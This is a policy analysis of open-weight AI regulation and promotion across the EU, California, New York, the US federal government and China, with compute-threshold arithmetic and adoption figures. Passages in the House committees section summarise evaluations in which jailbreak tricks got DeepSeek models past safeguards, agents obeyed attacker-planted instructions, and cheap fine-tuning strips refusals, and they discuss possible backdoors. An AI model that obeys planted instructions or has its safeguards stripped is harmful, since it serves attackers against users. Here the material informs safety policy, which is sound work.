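The Commission has stated that "most advanced" does not refer to a fixed level of capability, which is one weakness of the standard. A company could argue that its open model presents no systemic risk because it is well behind the best closed ones, even if it would have been at the frontier a year earlier. Danger could then accumulate, as it could under a marginal-risk test that always uses the latest release as its baseline. The Commission could avoid this by assessing what harm a model could do to today's hospitals and networks, as well as how it ranks against its rivals.

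### Measuring an academic model and Kimi K3

The academic-sized model in the earlier example has 32 billion parameters and 6 trillion training tokens, and took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. It falls below the systemic-risk line by a factor of about eight:

10²⁵ ÷ (1.2 × 10²⁴) ≈ 8.3

It is also about twelve times the threshold for general-purpose models. If releasing the model counts as placing it on the market, the university would have to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. It would not have to evaluate the model for dangerous capabilities unless the Commission designated the model as posing systemic risk.

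Kimi K3 is harder to place because its published specifications give the number of parameters but not a usable total for training compute. The formula can still show how much training data would take it over the line. With 104 billion active parameters, that is:

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 104 × 10⁹) ≈ 16 trillion tokens

The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model mentioned earlier was trained on 36 trillion tokens. If Moonshot used the same number for K3, training took about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly twice the threshold. The token count is an assumption based on another developer's model, but K3 would exceed the threshold with less than half as much data. K3 is therefore probably a model with systemic risk under the Act, and Moonshot would have to meet the full set of duties if it supplies K3 in the EU.

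Two other open models show that a large or capable model can fall below the threshold. Meta's Muse Spark Open is very large, but with only 42 billion active parameters it would need about 40 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek built R1, which was close to the frontier when it came out, on V3. DeepSeek's technical report for V3 gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. *DeepSeek*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, left open whether the systemic-risk duties would apply to R1. On these figures the presumption would not cover R1, so the Commission would have to designate the model for the duties to apply.

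### What the Code of Practice asks of open-weight developers

The Act sets broad duties, and the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers a detailed way to meet them. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that signs the Code can follow it to show that it meets its duties under the Act. A company that does not sign must explain how its own measures meet the same duties, and can expect more questions from the Commission.

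The safety chapter, published in final form in July 2025, is for models with systemic risk, whether their weights are open or closed. *Beyond the Binary* reports that the Code acknowledges that misuse of an open-weight model is hard to monitor, and so encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to the companies that will build on the model.

De Gregorio, who analysed the third draft, argued that many of the expected protections stop working once a model's weights are published. The developer cannot limit how many requests people make on their own machines, cut off a user or keep a watermark switched on. Publication affects some of the Act's duties for systemic-risk models more than others.

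| Duty | Before the weights are public | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model | Test the model and deliberately altered versions | Keep testing, without being able to change existing copies |
| Reduce its risks | Exclude data, add safeguards, delay or cancel the release | Publish a safer version, which users may ignore |
| Track and report serious incidents | Monitor tests and any hosted service | Rely largely on reports from victims, users and researchers |
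| Protect the weights | Guard against hackers and dishonest employees | Nothing left to protect from theft |

Under the final Code, the commitment to guard a model's weights ends when the developer makes them available for download. That makes sense for a rule against theft, but it leaves the developer with no equivalent duty to stop copies from spreading. But under the Commission's guidelines, the duty to assess and reduce risk lasts for the model's whole life.

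De Gregorio objected that rules requiring continued monitoring or control favour closed models, because an open-weight developer cannot see what people do with its model. The developer indeed cannot monitor private use, and a regulator should not penalise it for failing to do so. But it can still watch for dangerous modified versions on public sites, study published attacks and keep testing its own copy. If it learns of a serious problem, it can warn the public and withhold the next model.

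An open-weight developer's most important work under the Code therefore comes before release. Tests on strengthened versions of a model, like those OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, would be more useful for this work than refusal scores.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025, including DeepSeek's R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

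The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said requests about safety went to about ten companies with the most advanced models. About 20 companies received requests about copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reported that she confirmed Chinese companies were among the recipients. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* counted more than 30 companies in the copyright group and said they had neither published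 detailed training summaries nor joined informal talks. These requests can reach developers whose models qualify for the open-source exemption, because those developers must still publish a training summary.

The Commission has not publicly identified everyone it questioned on safety, so it is unclear whether Moonshot, Z.ai or DeepSeek had to answer. Later public attention went mostly to American companies. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in October for information about attacks by AI systems. In late November it was still seeking further details about their safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). No formal measure or fine against a named developer over an open-weight model appears to have become public by early December.

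The Commission's strongest power is of limited use against such a model. In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). OpenAI could comply by switching off a hosted model, but Moonshot could not retrieve the copies of K3 that Europeans had already downloaded.

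The Commission's chance to prevent harm comes between the notice that a model will cross 10²⁵ floating-point operations of training compute and the release of its weights. The Act does not require developers to obtain approval before release, so the Commission has to act on its own initiative during that period. An open letter described by Uuk urged the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about compute and test results, because the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about their own models. A developer that understated its compute could publish the weights before anyone checked.

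The Act applies to foreign developers that supply models in the EU, but fines are a weaker threat to a company with no European offices or customers. Such a company can also publish a model elsewhere and state clearly that the EU is excluded. If a European firm then builds the model into a product, the Commission would treat that firm as the model's provider. The firm would have legal duties concerning training data it has never seen, which gives it a strong reason to choose another model.

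### SB 1047 and its successors

California came close to regulating open weights more directly. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent their models, and many altered versions of them, from posing an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. They would also have had to be able to shut a model down.

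Supporters of open models objected that a developer cannot shut down a copy on someone else's computer. Legislators answered this objection by limiting the shutdown duty in the final bill to models and derivatives that the developer controlled. The dispute over altered versions was harder to resolve. The original developer would have remained responsible for taking care over versions that others fine-tuned cheaply, but anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have become the developer of a new covered model.

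De Gregorio made the same objection to the bill's standard of care as to Europe's monitoring rules. The best reply is that the developer controls the decision to publish and can find out beforehand how easily someone could make the model dangerous. A duty of reasonable care would not have made the developer liable for every crime committed with a copy. But nobody had established how much testing counted as reasonable, so a cautious company might have kept even a fairly safe model closed.

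Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could create a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. This is a good criticism of the bill's threshold, but it supports adding tests for small models more than leaving large ones unregulated.

California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and relies mainly on disclosure. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but drops the shutdown duty and the general duty of care over altered versions. Developers above the threshold must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

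SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify, so publishing the weights requires the same report as opening a hosted service. Someone who uses little compute to adapt another company's frontier model does not become a frontier developer, because the developer's own compute must reach the threshold. The law does not stop a developer from publishing a model it found dangerous in its own tests, provided it makes the required disclosures truthfully.

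New York's RAISE Act began closer to SB 1047. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It exempted accredited universities doing academic research. It also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of computing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law that December, after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

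The university exemption in the June text would have made little practical difference, since ordinary academic models are far below the threshold. They are also below SB 53's threshold, which applies to everyone, so that law does not cover them.

### Compute as a dividing line

A compute threshold has several advantages. Developers can estimate training compute before training starts, and the Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%. Compute reflects both the size of the model and the amount of training data, so regulators do not need to set a separate limit for each. The threshold also spares most universities from expensive safety testing without requiring regulators to examine their motives.

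The threshold works less well for specialised models. Evo 2's training compute was less than a quarter of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The model also probably falls outside the Act's rules for general-purpose models, because it generates DNA sequences rather than language, images or video. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁴ would therefore probably not cover Evo 2, but it would bring ordinary academic language models into the systemic-risk class.

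Better training methods also make a fixed compute threshold less informative, as R1 showed. Distillation adds to the problem because the Commission does not count the compute used to train the parent model. It does count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, but that may be small compared with what was used to develop the parent. A distilled model can therefore have abilities that took far more compute to develop than its reported total. New York's June text addressed this more directly by including distilled models above a cost threshold.

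The most serious gap for open weights is fine-tuning that uses little compute. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the academic example, that threshold is about 4 × 10²³ operations, or training the same model on another 2 trillion tokens. For a model at the systemic-risk line, it is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

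A model can be made dangerous with far less compute than the threshold at which a modifier becomes a provider. Fine-tuning K3 on 300 million tokens, the amount that the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood, would take about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 1/18,000 of that threshold. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications currently meet it. But a lower threshold would burden thousands of harmless projects, and an anonymous person who strips a model's safeguards is unlikely to file the required documents.

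The one-third rule is easier to defend if the original developer has to account for every modification below the threshold. The Commission justified the rule partly by arguing that a developer cannot reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change a model's systemic risk. But a developer can foresee that people will remove refusals or fine-tune the model for hacking, because people have done both to earlier models. It should therefore assess the risks of those changes before publishing the weights.

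The Commission can adjust the threshold, and the law firm Pinsent Masons describes keeping it current as a legal duty. If the Commission raised it to California's 10²⁶, fewer companies would have to contest the presumption. But the presumption would probably no longer cover K3, which would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach the new threshold. The Commission would then have to designate models like K3 one by one, and test them early enough to act before their developers published the weights.

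## Government promotion of open models in the United States and China

The rules in Europe, California and New York apply to companies that have already chosen to build a model. The US and Chinese governments also try to influence what companies build and publish, because each wants other countries to rely on its technology. The US government has proposed helping open-model developers find computing power and customers. The Chinese government gives its developers political backing and, according to US congressional investigators, state money. People in both capitals are discussing limits for the most dangerous models, but most of the support does not depend on a test for dangerous capabilities.

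### The US Action Plan

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The full text, held in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), has a section headed "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI". It gives mostly practical reasons for supporting open models: startups can adapt them without depending on one supplier, organisations can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and academics need weights and training data for rigorous experiments. The plan also claims that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in business and research.

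Under the plan, the decision to publish a model is "fundamentally up to the developer", and the government's job is to create a supportive environment. The plan recommends five actions. The government would help develop a financial market for computing power, so that a startup or university could buy a large amount for a short time without signing a long contract. Two actions would expand NAIRR, the public research programme, and another would produce a national strategy for AI research. NTIA would also bring companies and other groups together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models.

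These actions would do more for people who use or study models than for anyone trying to train a leading one. Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research* welcomed the plan but warned that spreading computing power across all of academia leaves too little in any one place to train a strong model. If a programme divided 10,000 chips equally among 500 research groups, each would get 20, and a training run that takes the whole cluster a month would take one group over 40 years. The problem is real, although the newsletter's author has an interest in concentrated funding because he helped write Ai2's submission on the plan and wants more money for fully open models.

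Under the plan, NIST would publish guidance to help agencies evaluate the AI systems they use, and several agencies would support research into better tests. CAISI would work with developers to assess frontier models for national security risks. For biosecurity, institutions that receive federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and customers. Such screening complements a policy of openness. But the plan does not make support for open models conditional on any of these measures, so a developer could accept the help and publish an untested model.

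The plan also encourages scientists to publish more data. Federally funded researchers would have to disclose the "non-proprietary, non-sensitive" datasets that AI models use in their work, and the government would consider sequencing the genomes of life on federal land, partly to train biological models. The effect on safety depends on what counts as sensitive. If the term covered detailed measurements of what makes a virus more harmful, approved scientists could still access them through the secure computing facilities that the plan proposes for restricted federal data.

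### China's reasons for openness

Xi Jinping endorsed open source at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, quotes his call to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". That week, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will have its headquarters in Shanghai. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, compare WAICO to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up a decade earlier to finance development. WAICO would mainly offer access to AI models instead of loans.

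Cheung and Wang attribute China's openness largely to its shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder told investors in May that the country had only 5% as much as the United States. When a Chinese company publishes its weights, developers around the world can improve the model at their own expense, and Chinese chipmakers can tune their hardware to it. Publishing also helps companies overcome foreign distrust. A Zhipu manager said that without openness his company could not enter the American market, because customers there would not accept its hosted service. In China, banks, agencies and the army can run a downloaded model offline on confidential data.

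*Two Loops* (2026), a research paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, adds an industrial reason. According to the paper, open models reduce the computing power factories need to deploy AI, and the factories then generate data for building further systems. Controls on training chips might therefore do little to stop China from gaining an advantage in manufacturing.

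Some of America's allies and partners already use Chinese models in publicly supported projects. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, which Japan's national AI programme helped fund, turned out to be an adaptation of DeepSeek V3. It was the largest Japanese model when it came out in March. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Chinese law professor Zhang Huibin, whom Cheung and Wang quote, expects countries that accept such models to accept Chinese technical standards with them. That could happen if their engineers come to rely on Chinese tools and future Chinese releases. But it is far from automatic, because Japan can keep running its existing copy without adopting any rule from Beijing.

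### Limits under discussion in Beijing

In the speech in which Xi supported open source, he also called for stronger risk awareness and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster's reading of that support as conditional is therefore more convincing than Homeland Security Newswire's description of it as unconditional. China's planning ministry has since linked open-source sharing to compliance systems, and its standards body has begun drafting rules on how developers release and reuse open models. "Compliance" could include censorship, among other things. Webster points out that Mandarin generally uses the same word for "security" and "safety", so a Chinese security review would not necessarily test whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

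Some Chinese scholars have proposed that kind of test. At a roundtable convened by the Supreme People's Court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three levels of control. Developers of basic open-source technology would file information with a regulator. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Developers could publish technology central to national security only in tightly limited ways, if at all. Huang Li wants a list of models that developers may not publish, including any whose weights could help someone make the components of biological or chemical weapons.

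These proposals were not law when Cheung and Wang described them in August, but officials appeared interested. Reuters had reported in July that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions that would cover open weights. Anyone abroad can download published weights, so an export restriction would in practice require companies to keep them private.

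The best evidence against an imminent restriction is the models that Chinese companies have been able to publish. Webster noted that Beijing could have stopped the release of K3 and evidently did not find the risk unacceptable. He thought a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos might change that. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was a partial test, because it reportedly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits and Zhipu still published the weights. Beijing might respond differently to a model that matched Mythos in every respect.

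Two reasons officials may have had for confidence have since weakened. Chinese experts told Webster that American companies would probably encounter new dangers first, giving Beijing time to block a Chinese release. As the gap between American and Chinese companies narrows, Beijing has less time to do so. A Zhipu engineer told Cheung and Wang in July that few people had the hardware to run China's most advanced models at a threatening scale. However, GLM-5.3 needs much less hardware than K3.

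Chinese companies also keep models closed for commercial reasons, so another closed model would not prove that the Chinese government has changed its policy. ByteDance has not published its Doubao models. Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own service. It resumed publishing weights with Qwen 3.8 but asked outside hosts for a share of their revenue.

### What the House committees found

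The House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee published their *Joint Investigation Report* on 20 November 2026, after a seven-month investigation. The committees examined how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, use Chinese models, and asked whether American policy gives companies a good alternative.

A House Homeland Security Committee report found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, although much of that use was hard to track. Companies chose them because they were cheap, adaptable and performed close to the frontier. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reported that American models could cost up to 30 times more per token when companies bought access from a provider. Airbnb told the committees that closed models gave it only "limited flexibility".

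The committees argued that China was deliberately encouraging dependence. Its State Council has ordered the construction of an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", and state investment funds and subsidised computing help developers survive heavy losses. The committees expect costs to rise once customers have adopted the models. Mozilla recorded that DeepSeek had already raised its list price for output in August to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the earlier level, the first such increase by an open-model developer.

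Published weights limit this pressure. If DeepSeek charges too much for a model it has already published, another company can host the same model for less. A customer is more exposed if it needs the next version and that version comes with a restrictive licence or without weights. Switching is easier for some companies than for others. Mint reported that Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", but Cursor belongs to SpaceX, which develops its own Grok models.

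The committees' case on security was weaker. They concluded that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. Uren called this part "a bit handwavy", because any AI system might have hidden faults, and he was reassured by the precautions companies described. DoorDash, for example, said it treats a model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and checks that nobody has altered the files. But the three companies that answered Congress's questions are not a representative sample. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, who expected companies and utilities to ignore security to cut costs.

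Tests of particular models provide more specific evidence, much of it collected by the Manhattan Institute. In 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when evaluators used common tricks to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. AI agents running on DeepSeek's models were also 12 times more likely to obey instructions planted by an attacker. The security company CrowdStrike found that mentioning politically sensitive subjects, such as Tibet, made DeepSeek's R1 up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argued that policymakers should judge Chinese models by their capabilities as well as by how far they trail American ones.

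These results matter to a bank whose customer-service agent reads messages from strangers, but much less for deliberate misuse, because an attacker can strip the safeguards from an American open-weight model too. They also do not show that open weights make a model easier to hijack, since OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model in the CAISI study. The Manhattan Institute acknowledged that there is no public evidence of a state-planted backdoor (a hidden instruction that changes a model's behaviour) in any Chinese model. It still thinks users in critical systems should not have to prove that a model has no backdoor. That is sensible for a power grid, but applying the same rule to a restaurant's booking assistant would be expensive.

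The committees made 12 recommendations. They would bar Chinese models from federal systems and contracts. Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* adds that the recommendations would remove these models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them. A standard for where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components in an AI product, would help buyers find models that suppliers have renamed or built into other products.

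The national open-weight initiative is the recommendation most relevant to promotion. The government would offer developers computing power, evaluation facilities and lawful access to leading American models for training, and would be an early buyer of the resulting models. Uren wrote that the committees also suggested a public competition like those run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He strongly supported the initiative because efforts to hold back Chinese laboratories had not worked as well as hoped.

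In a July letter to DoorDash, the chairmen supported "appropriately tailored safeguards" for sensitive and high-risk uses, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. Those safeguards concern where American companies use Chinese models. The initiative does not clearly require similar safeguards as a condition of release, although the committees' warning that anyone can cheaply strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model applies equally to a model partly funded by American taxpayers.

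### The Open-Source AI Leadership Act and the elections

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would turn part of this agenda into law. Representative Gabe Evans introduced the bill on 27 August 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026). It would direct the Commerce Department to support the adoption of American open models, for example by identifying barriers and coordinating with companies. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that the bill also aims to publicise the risks of Chinese models.

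Rep. Gabe Evans (2026) said in his announcement that the bill would also encourage "commonsense guardrails" to protect consumers, but this would not require developers to show that their models cannot help with an attack. Warnings about Chinese models would not impose that requirement either. If the department promoted an American model with the same hacking ability as a Chinese one, it would increase America's market share without reducing the danger.

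A House subcommittee approved the bill on 1 September, five days after it was introduced. The bill still needed to pass the full committee, the House and the Senate. If it has not become law when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses, and a member of the next Congress would have to reintroduce it.

Democrats will control that Congress, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats after November's elections, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Evans and the chairmen who led the investigation of Chinese models are Republicans, and their party will lose control of the committees that decide which bills advance. The recommendations could still survive, because members of both parties support restricting China's access to American technology.

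The new majority may be more willing to attach safety conditions. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting a frontier-model bill to expand incident reporting. Leadership Now Project, an association of business leaders, has asked that the government be able to halt the deployment of models that could cause a catastrophe. That power would help with an open-weight model only if the government could use it before publication. But none of these plans specifically promotes open models, and a Democratic bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

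### Antitrust protection in exchange for open releases

The Manhattan Institute's proposal depends on an antitrust "safe harbor" that the largest AI companies want from Congress. This legal protection would let them work together against security threats, including distillation by Chinese companies. Antitrust law limits cooperation between competitors, and companies worry that sharing information or coordinating their defences could expose them to lawsuits.

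The institute would grant this protection only in return for scheduled open releases that pass an independent risk evaluation. It thinks businesses hesitate to build on American open models because releases are voluntary and irregular. With a schedule, they could plan products around the next version, and competition between hosting companies would push prices towards the cost of computing.

The institute admits that few models may be both competitive and safe enough to publish, and they must also not expose a company's valuable technology. CAISI's July estimates give an idea of how narrow the range might be. CAISI put GLM-5.2 about six months behind the best closed models in general ability and about four months behind in cyber ability. Suppose an American company publishes a formerly leading closed model L months after its launch. Its general ability exceeds GLM-5.2's if L is less than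 six. Its cyber ability is no greater than GLM-5.2's if L is more than four:

4 < L < 6

A model published after five months would therefore be competitive without adding to the hacking ability that people could already download. But the UK AI Security Institute put GLM-5.2 almost seven months behind on long attacks against simulated networks. By that measure, L would have to be close to seven months, and the American model would no longer lead in general ability. The estimates are approximate, and each new Chinese release changes the range. The calculation covers only marginal risk, so an independent evaluator would also need a fixed limit to stop small increases from accumulating.

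If a company loses its legal protection whenever a model fails, the schedule also gives it a strong reason to press for a pass, and the evaluator may feel responsible for the consequences. A better contract would let the company keep its protection after a failure if it published a less capable model or tried again after removing the dangerous ability. Congress would also have to decide who pays the evaluators and whether companies may choose them.

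### What the adoption figures can show

The case for promotion usually starts with numbers showing that Chinese open models are ahead. The numbers measure different things.

| Figure | Reported by | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models had 41% of downloads on Hugging Face and American ones 36.5%, February 2025 to February 2026 | Manhattan Institute | Developers' interest | Whether anyone ran the models, and how much |
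| People have made 151,448 models from Qwen | Manhattan Institute | How often people adapt it | How many of those versions are useful |
| Open models received 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter in August 2026 | Uren | Heavy use by this service's customers | Models on private servers, and access bought directly from closed providers |
| American models cost up to 30 times more per token | Uren | The largest gap in price | The typical gap, and the cost of running a model oneself |
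| 79% of surveyed developers use open models and 71% use closed ones | Mozilla | Wide adoption, often of both kinds | How much work each kind does |

OpenRouter is an American service that sends customers' requests to different models. Its figures leave out companies that run models on their own servers, so the committees warned that they could greatly understate the use of Chinese models. The figures could also overstate the open share, because they leave out companies that buy everything directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and because OpenRouter probably attracts customers who like to compare prices. The 60% covers all open models, not only Chinese ones.

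Counting tokens also gives cheap models a larger share than counting spending would. If a company spends $100 on an open model and $100 on a closed one that costs ten times as much per token, the open model processes about 91% of the company's tokens. That figure accurately describes the volume of use, but the open model receives only half of the revenue.

Price comparisons vary just as much. The committees' figure of 30 times is a maximum. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model cost 60% as much as the leading closed model, which makes the closed model about 1.7 times as expensive. A cheap model may also need several attempts at a task that a better one finishes on the first try. Its price advantage is large for simple, repetitive work but may disappear for difficult work.

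Mozilla's survey is the most useful guide to how a government could increase adoption of open models. Developers put open models into production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Only 17% of developers named poor performance as an obstacle, while 24% named maintenance, 23% the difficulty of deployment and 22% a lack of specialised support. Technical help for small businesses might solve those problems, but training a stronger American model would not. This makes NTIA's modest role in the Action Plan more valuable than it first seems. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but these results do not particularly favour its cause.

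Another inexpensive first step is to make licences more permissive. The Manhattan Institute found that 81% of Chinese releases with over 20 billion parameters used one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29% of American ones. An agency that funds a model could require such a licence, which would make the model more attractive to businesses without making it more capable of harm.

### Three objections to promotion

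Public support could speed the spread of dangerous capabilities. In the committees' initiative, "lawful access" to leading American models for training means authorised distillation. A small company could train its own model to reproduce abilities that OpenAI or Anthropic spent years developing, then publish it. Supporters can reply that China will publish comparable models anyway, and that an American one may resist hijacking better. This is persuasive for a model no more capable than existing open ones. It does not justify helping a developer surpass them, because if an American model comes out two months before its Chinese equivalent, defenders have two months less to prepare.

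The government could reduce this risk by controlling what it shares. Leading companies could supply examples of customer service, translation and ordinary programming, but withhold work on exploits and dangerous pathogens. Like filtering training data, this would work more reliably for biology than for hacking. The companies would probably want payment, since they would be helping to train cheaper competitors.

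Critics can also point out that the market already supplies open models without government help. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August had open weights. But seven of those eight were Chinese, and Uren judged that American models from Meta, NVIDIA and Thinking Machines were not as good. Whether the market has failed therefore depends on what the government wants, since a company that only needs a cheap model already has many to choose from. Brookings' *Why Open-Weight Models Are Crucial for American AI Leadership* argues that users worldwide will adopt the best models wherever they come from, so American companies should compete on quality rather than rely on trade barriers. It compares restrictions on Chinese models to America's tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says raised prices at home while Chinese manufacturers gained ground abroad.

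Governments have the clearest case for funding open-model work that companies have little reason to fund themselves. Few companies publish their training data, maintain tools that competitors can use, or pay for evaluations that benefit everyone. Subsidising this work is also safer than subsidising another model near the frontier. A subsidy for Meta's next release would be harder to defend, because Meta already publishes strong models for its own commercial reasons and might take the money without doing anything more.

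A third position accepts promotion only below a danger threshold. In 2024, NTIA recommended a step towards this by asking the government to define which models need testing before developers publish their weights, and to make the results public where possible. *Beyond the Binary* and the Chinese proposals for tiered control would also place fewer restrictions on ordinary models than on dangerous ones. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) argues that an incident involving a powerful open model could cause a public backlash in both countries and damage the whole open ecosystem, which gives supporters of openness a reason to accept a threshold.

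Customers want models close to the frontier, where the danger is greatest, but they do not all want the same abilities. Airbnb needs a model that answers guests politely in many languages and does not need one that can break into a network. If governments based the threshold on tests of hacking and biological ability, they could still promote a customer-service model even if it scored very well on general tasks. Coding models would be the hardest cases, because the skills that make them valuable to companies like Cursor also make them useful to attackers.

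### Safety conditions for each kind of support

A government that funds, buys from or protects a developer can ask for something in return. The United States already does this for other purposes. Under the Action Plan, agencies should buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias". A contract condition about cyberattacks would be no more unusual, and it would be easier to measure.

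| Tool | Example | Safety condition attached | Condition a government could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | The committees' proposed initiative | Shared evaluation facilities, but no stated duty to pass a test | Provide computing power in stages, and require a capability test before publication |
| Procurement | Federal purchases of American open models | None specifically on dangerous capabilities | Sign the contract before release, with a right to delay publication |
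| Convening | NTIA's work with small businesses; Evans's bill | Encouragement of consumer guardrails in the bill | Recommend only models that CAISI has tested |
| Legal protection | The Manhattan Institute's safe harbour | An independent risk evaluation before each release | Publish the pass mark, and protect companies that report a failure |

In each case the test should cover a strengthened version of the model, as OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss did. Timing matters most for procurement, because agencies usually buy existing products, and by then the developer has published the weights. An agency that refuses to buy a dangerous model protects its own systems but does nothing about the copies already online.

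Funding gives the US government the most influence over developers who cannot afford a large training run without it. It has little effect on a company as rich as Meta, though Meta might accept conditions in exchange for antitrust protection. Convening developers gives the government even less influence, since a developer loses almost nothing by missing a meeting. China's government needs such bargains less because it can order a company not to release a model, but it also has to decide which models are too dangerous to release.

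Conditions on support are much easier to enforce than MacCarthy's proposed ban on models that fail testing, because the government can withhold the next payment instead of searching websites and private servers for forbidden weights. But any developer can refuse the money and publish anyway, so the government would still have to require the test by law to stop a dangerous release by a company that does not need its help.

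## NAIRR and what public research resources do and do not imply

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers computing time, data, software and training for projects they propose themselves, rather than funding any particular model. A vote for NAIRR is not necessarily a vote for open release, even though some projects study open models and others create new ones, because NAIRR's main published terms contain no specific rule on model weights. No single project is likely to get enough computing power to train a frontier model, but one may get enough to make an existing model more dangerous.

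### From the 2020 Act to the operations centre

Congress asked for a plan for the NAIRR in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. In June 2021 the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the White House science office appointed 12 experts from universities, government and private organisations to the NAIRR Task Force, which presented its plan in *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023). The task force argued that leading AI research depended on computing power and data that few people outside wealthy companies and universities could obtain.

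The plan would have cost $2.6 billion over six years. Agencies would have spent $2.25 billion of that on computers, data and other resources, in three rounds of $750 million to keep the equipment up to date. An independent organisation would have run NAIRR for $55 million to $65 million a year. The NAIRR Task Force also wanted at least one supercomputer that could train models with a trillion parameters. Training such a model on 10 trillion tokens, with all its parameters active, would take 6 × 10²⁵ operations, six times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. At that scale, NAIRR would have had to decide what to do with potentially dangerous models of its own.

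NAIRR began as a pilot in January 2024 under President Biden's 2023 executive order. It continued after President Trump revoked the order, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*. NSF counted over 800 research projects and more than 25 private partners by September 2026. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) gives a figure of about 900, which includes educators as well as research teams.

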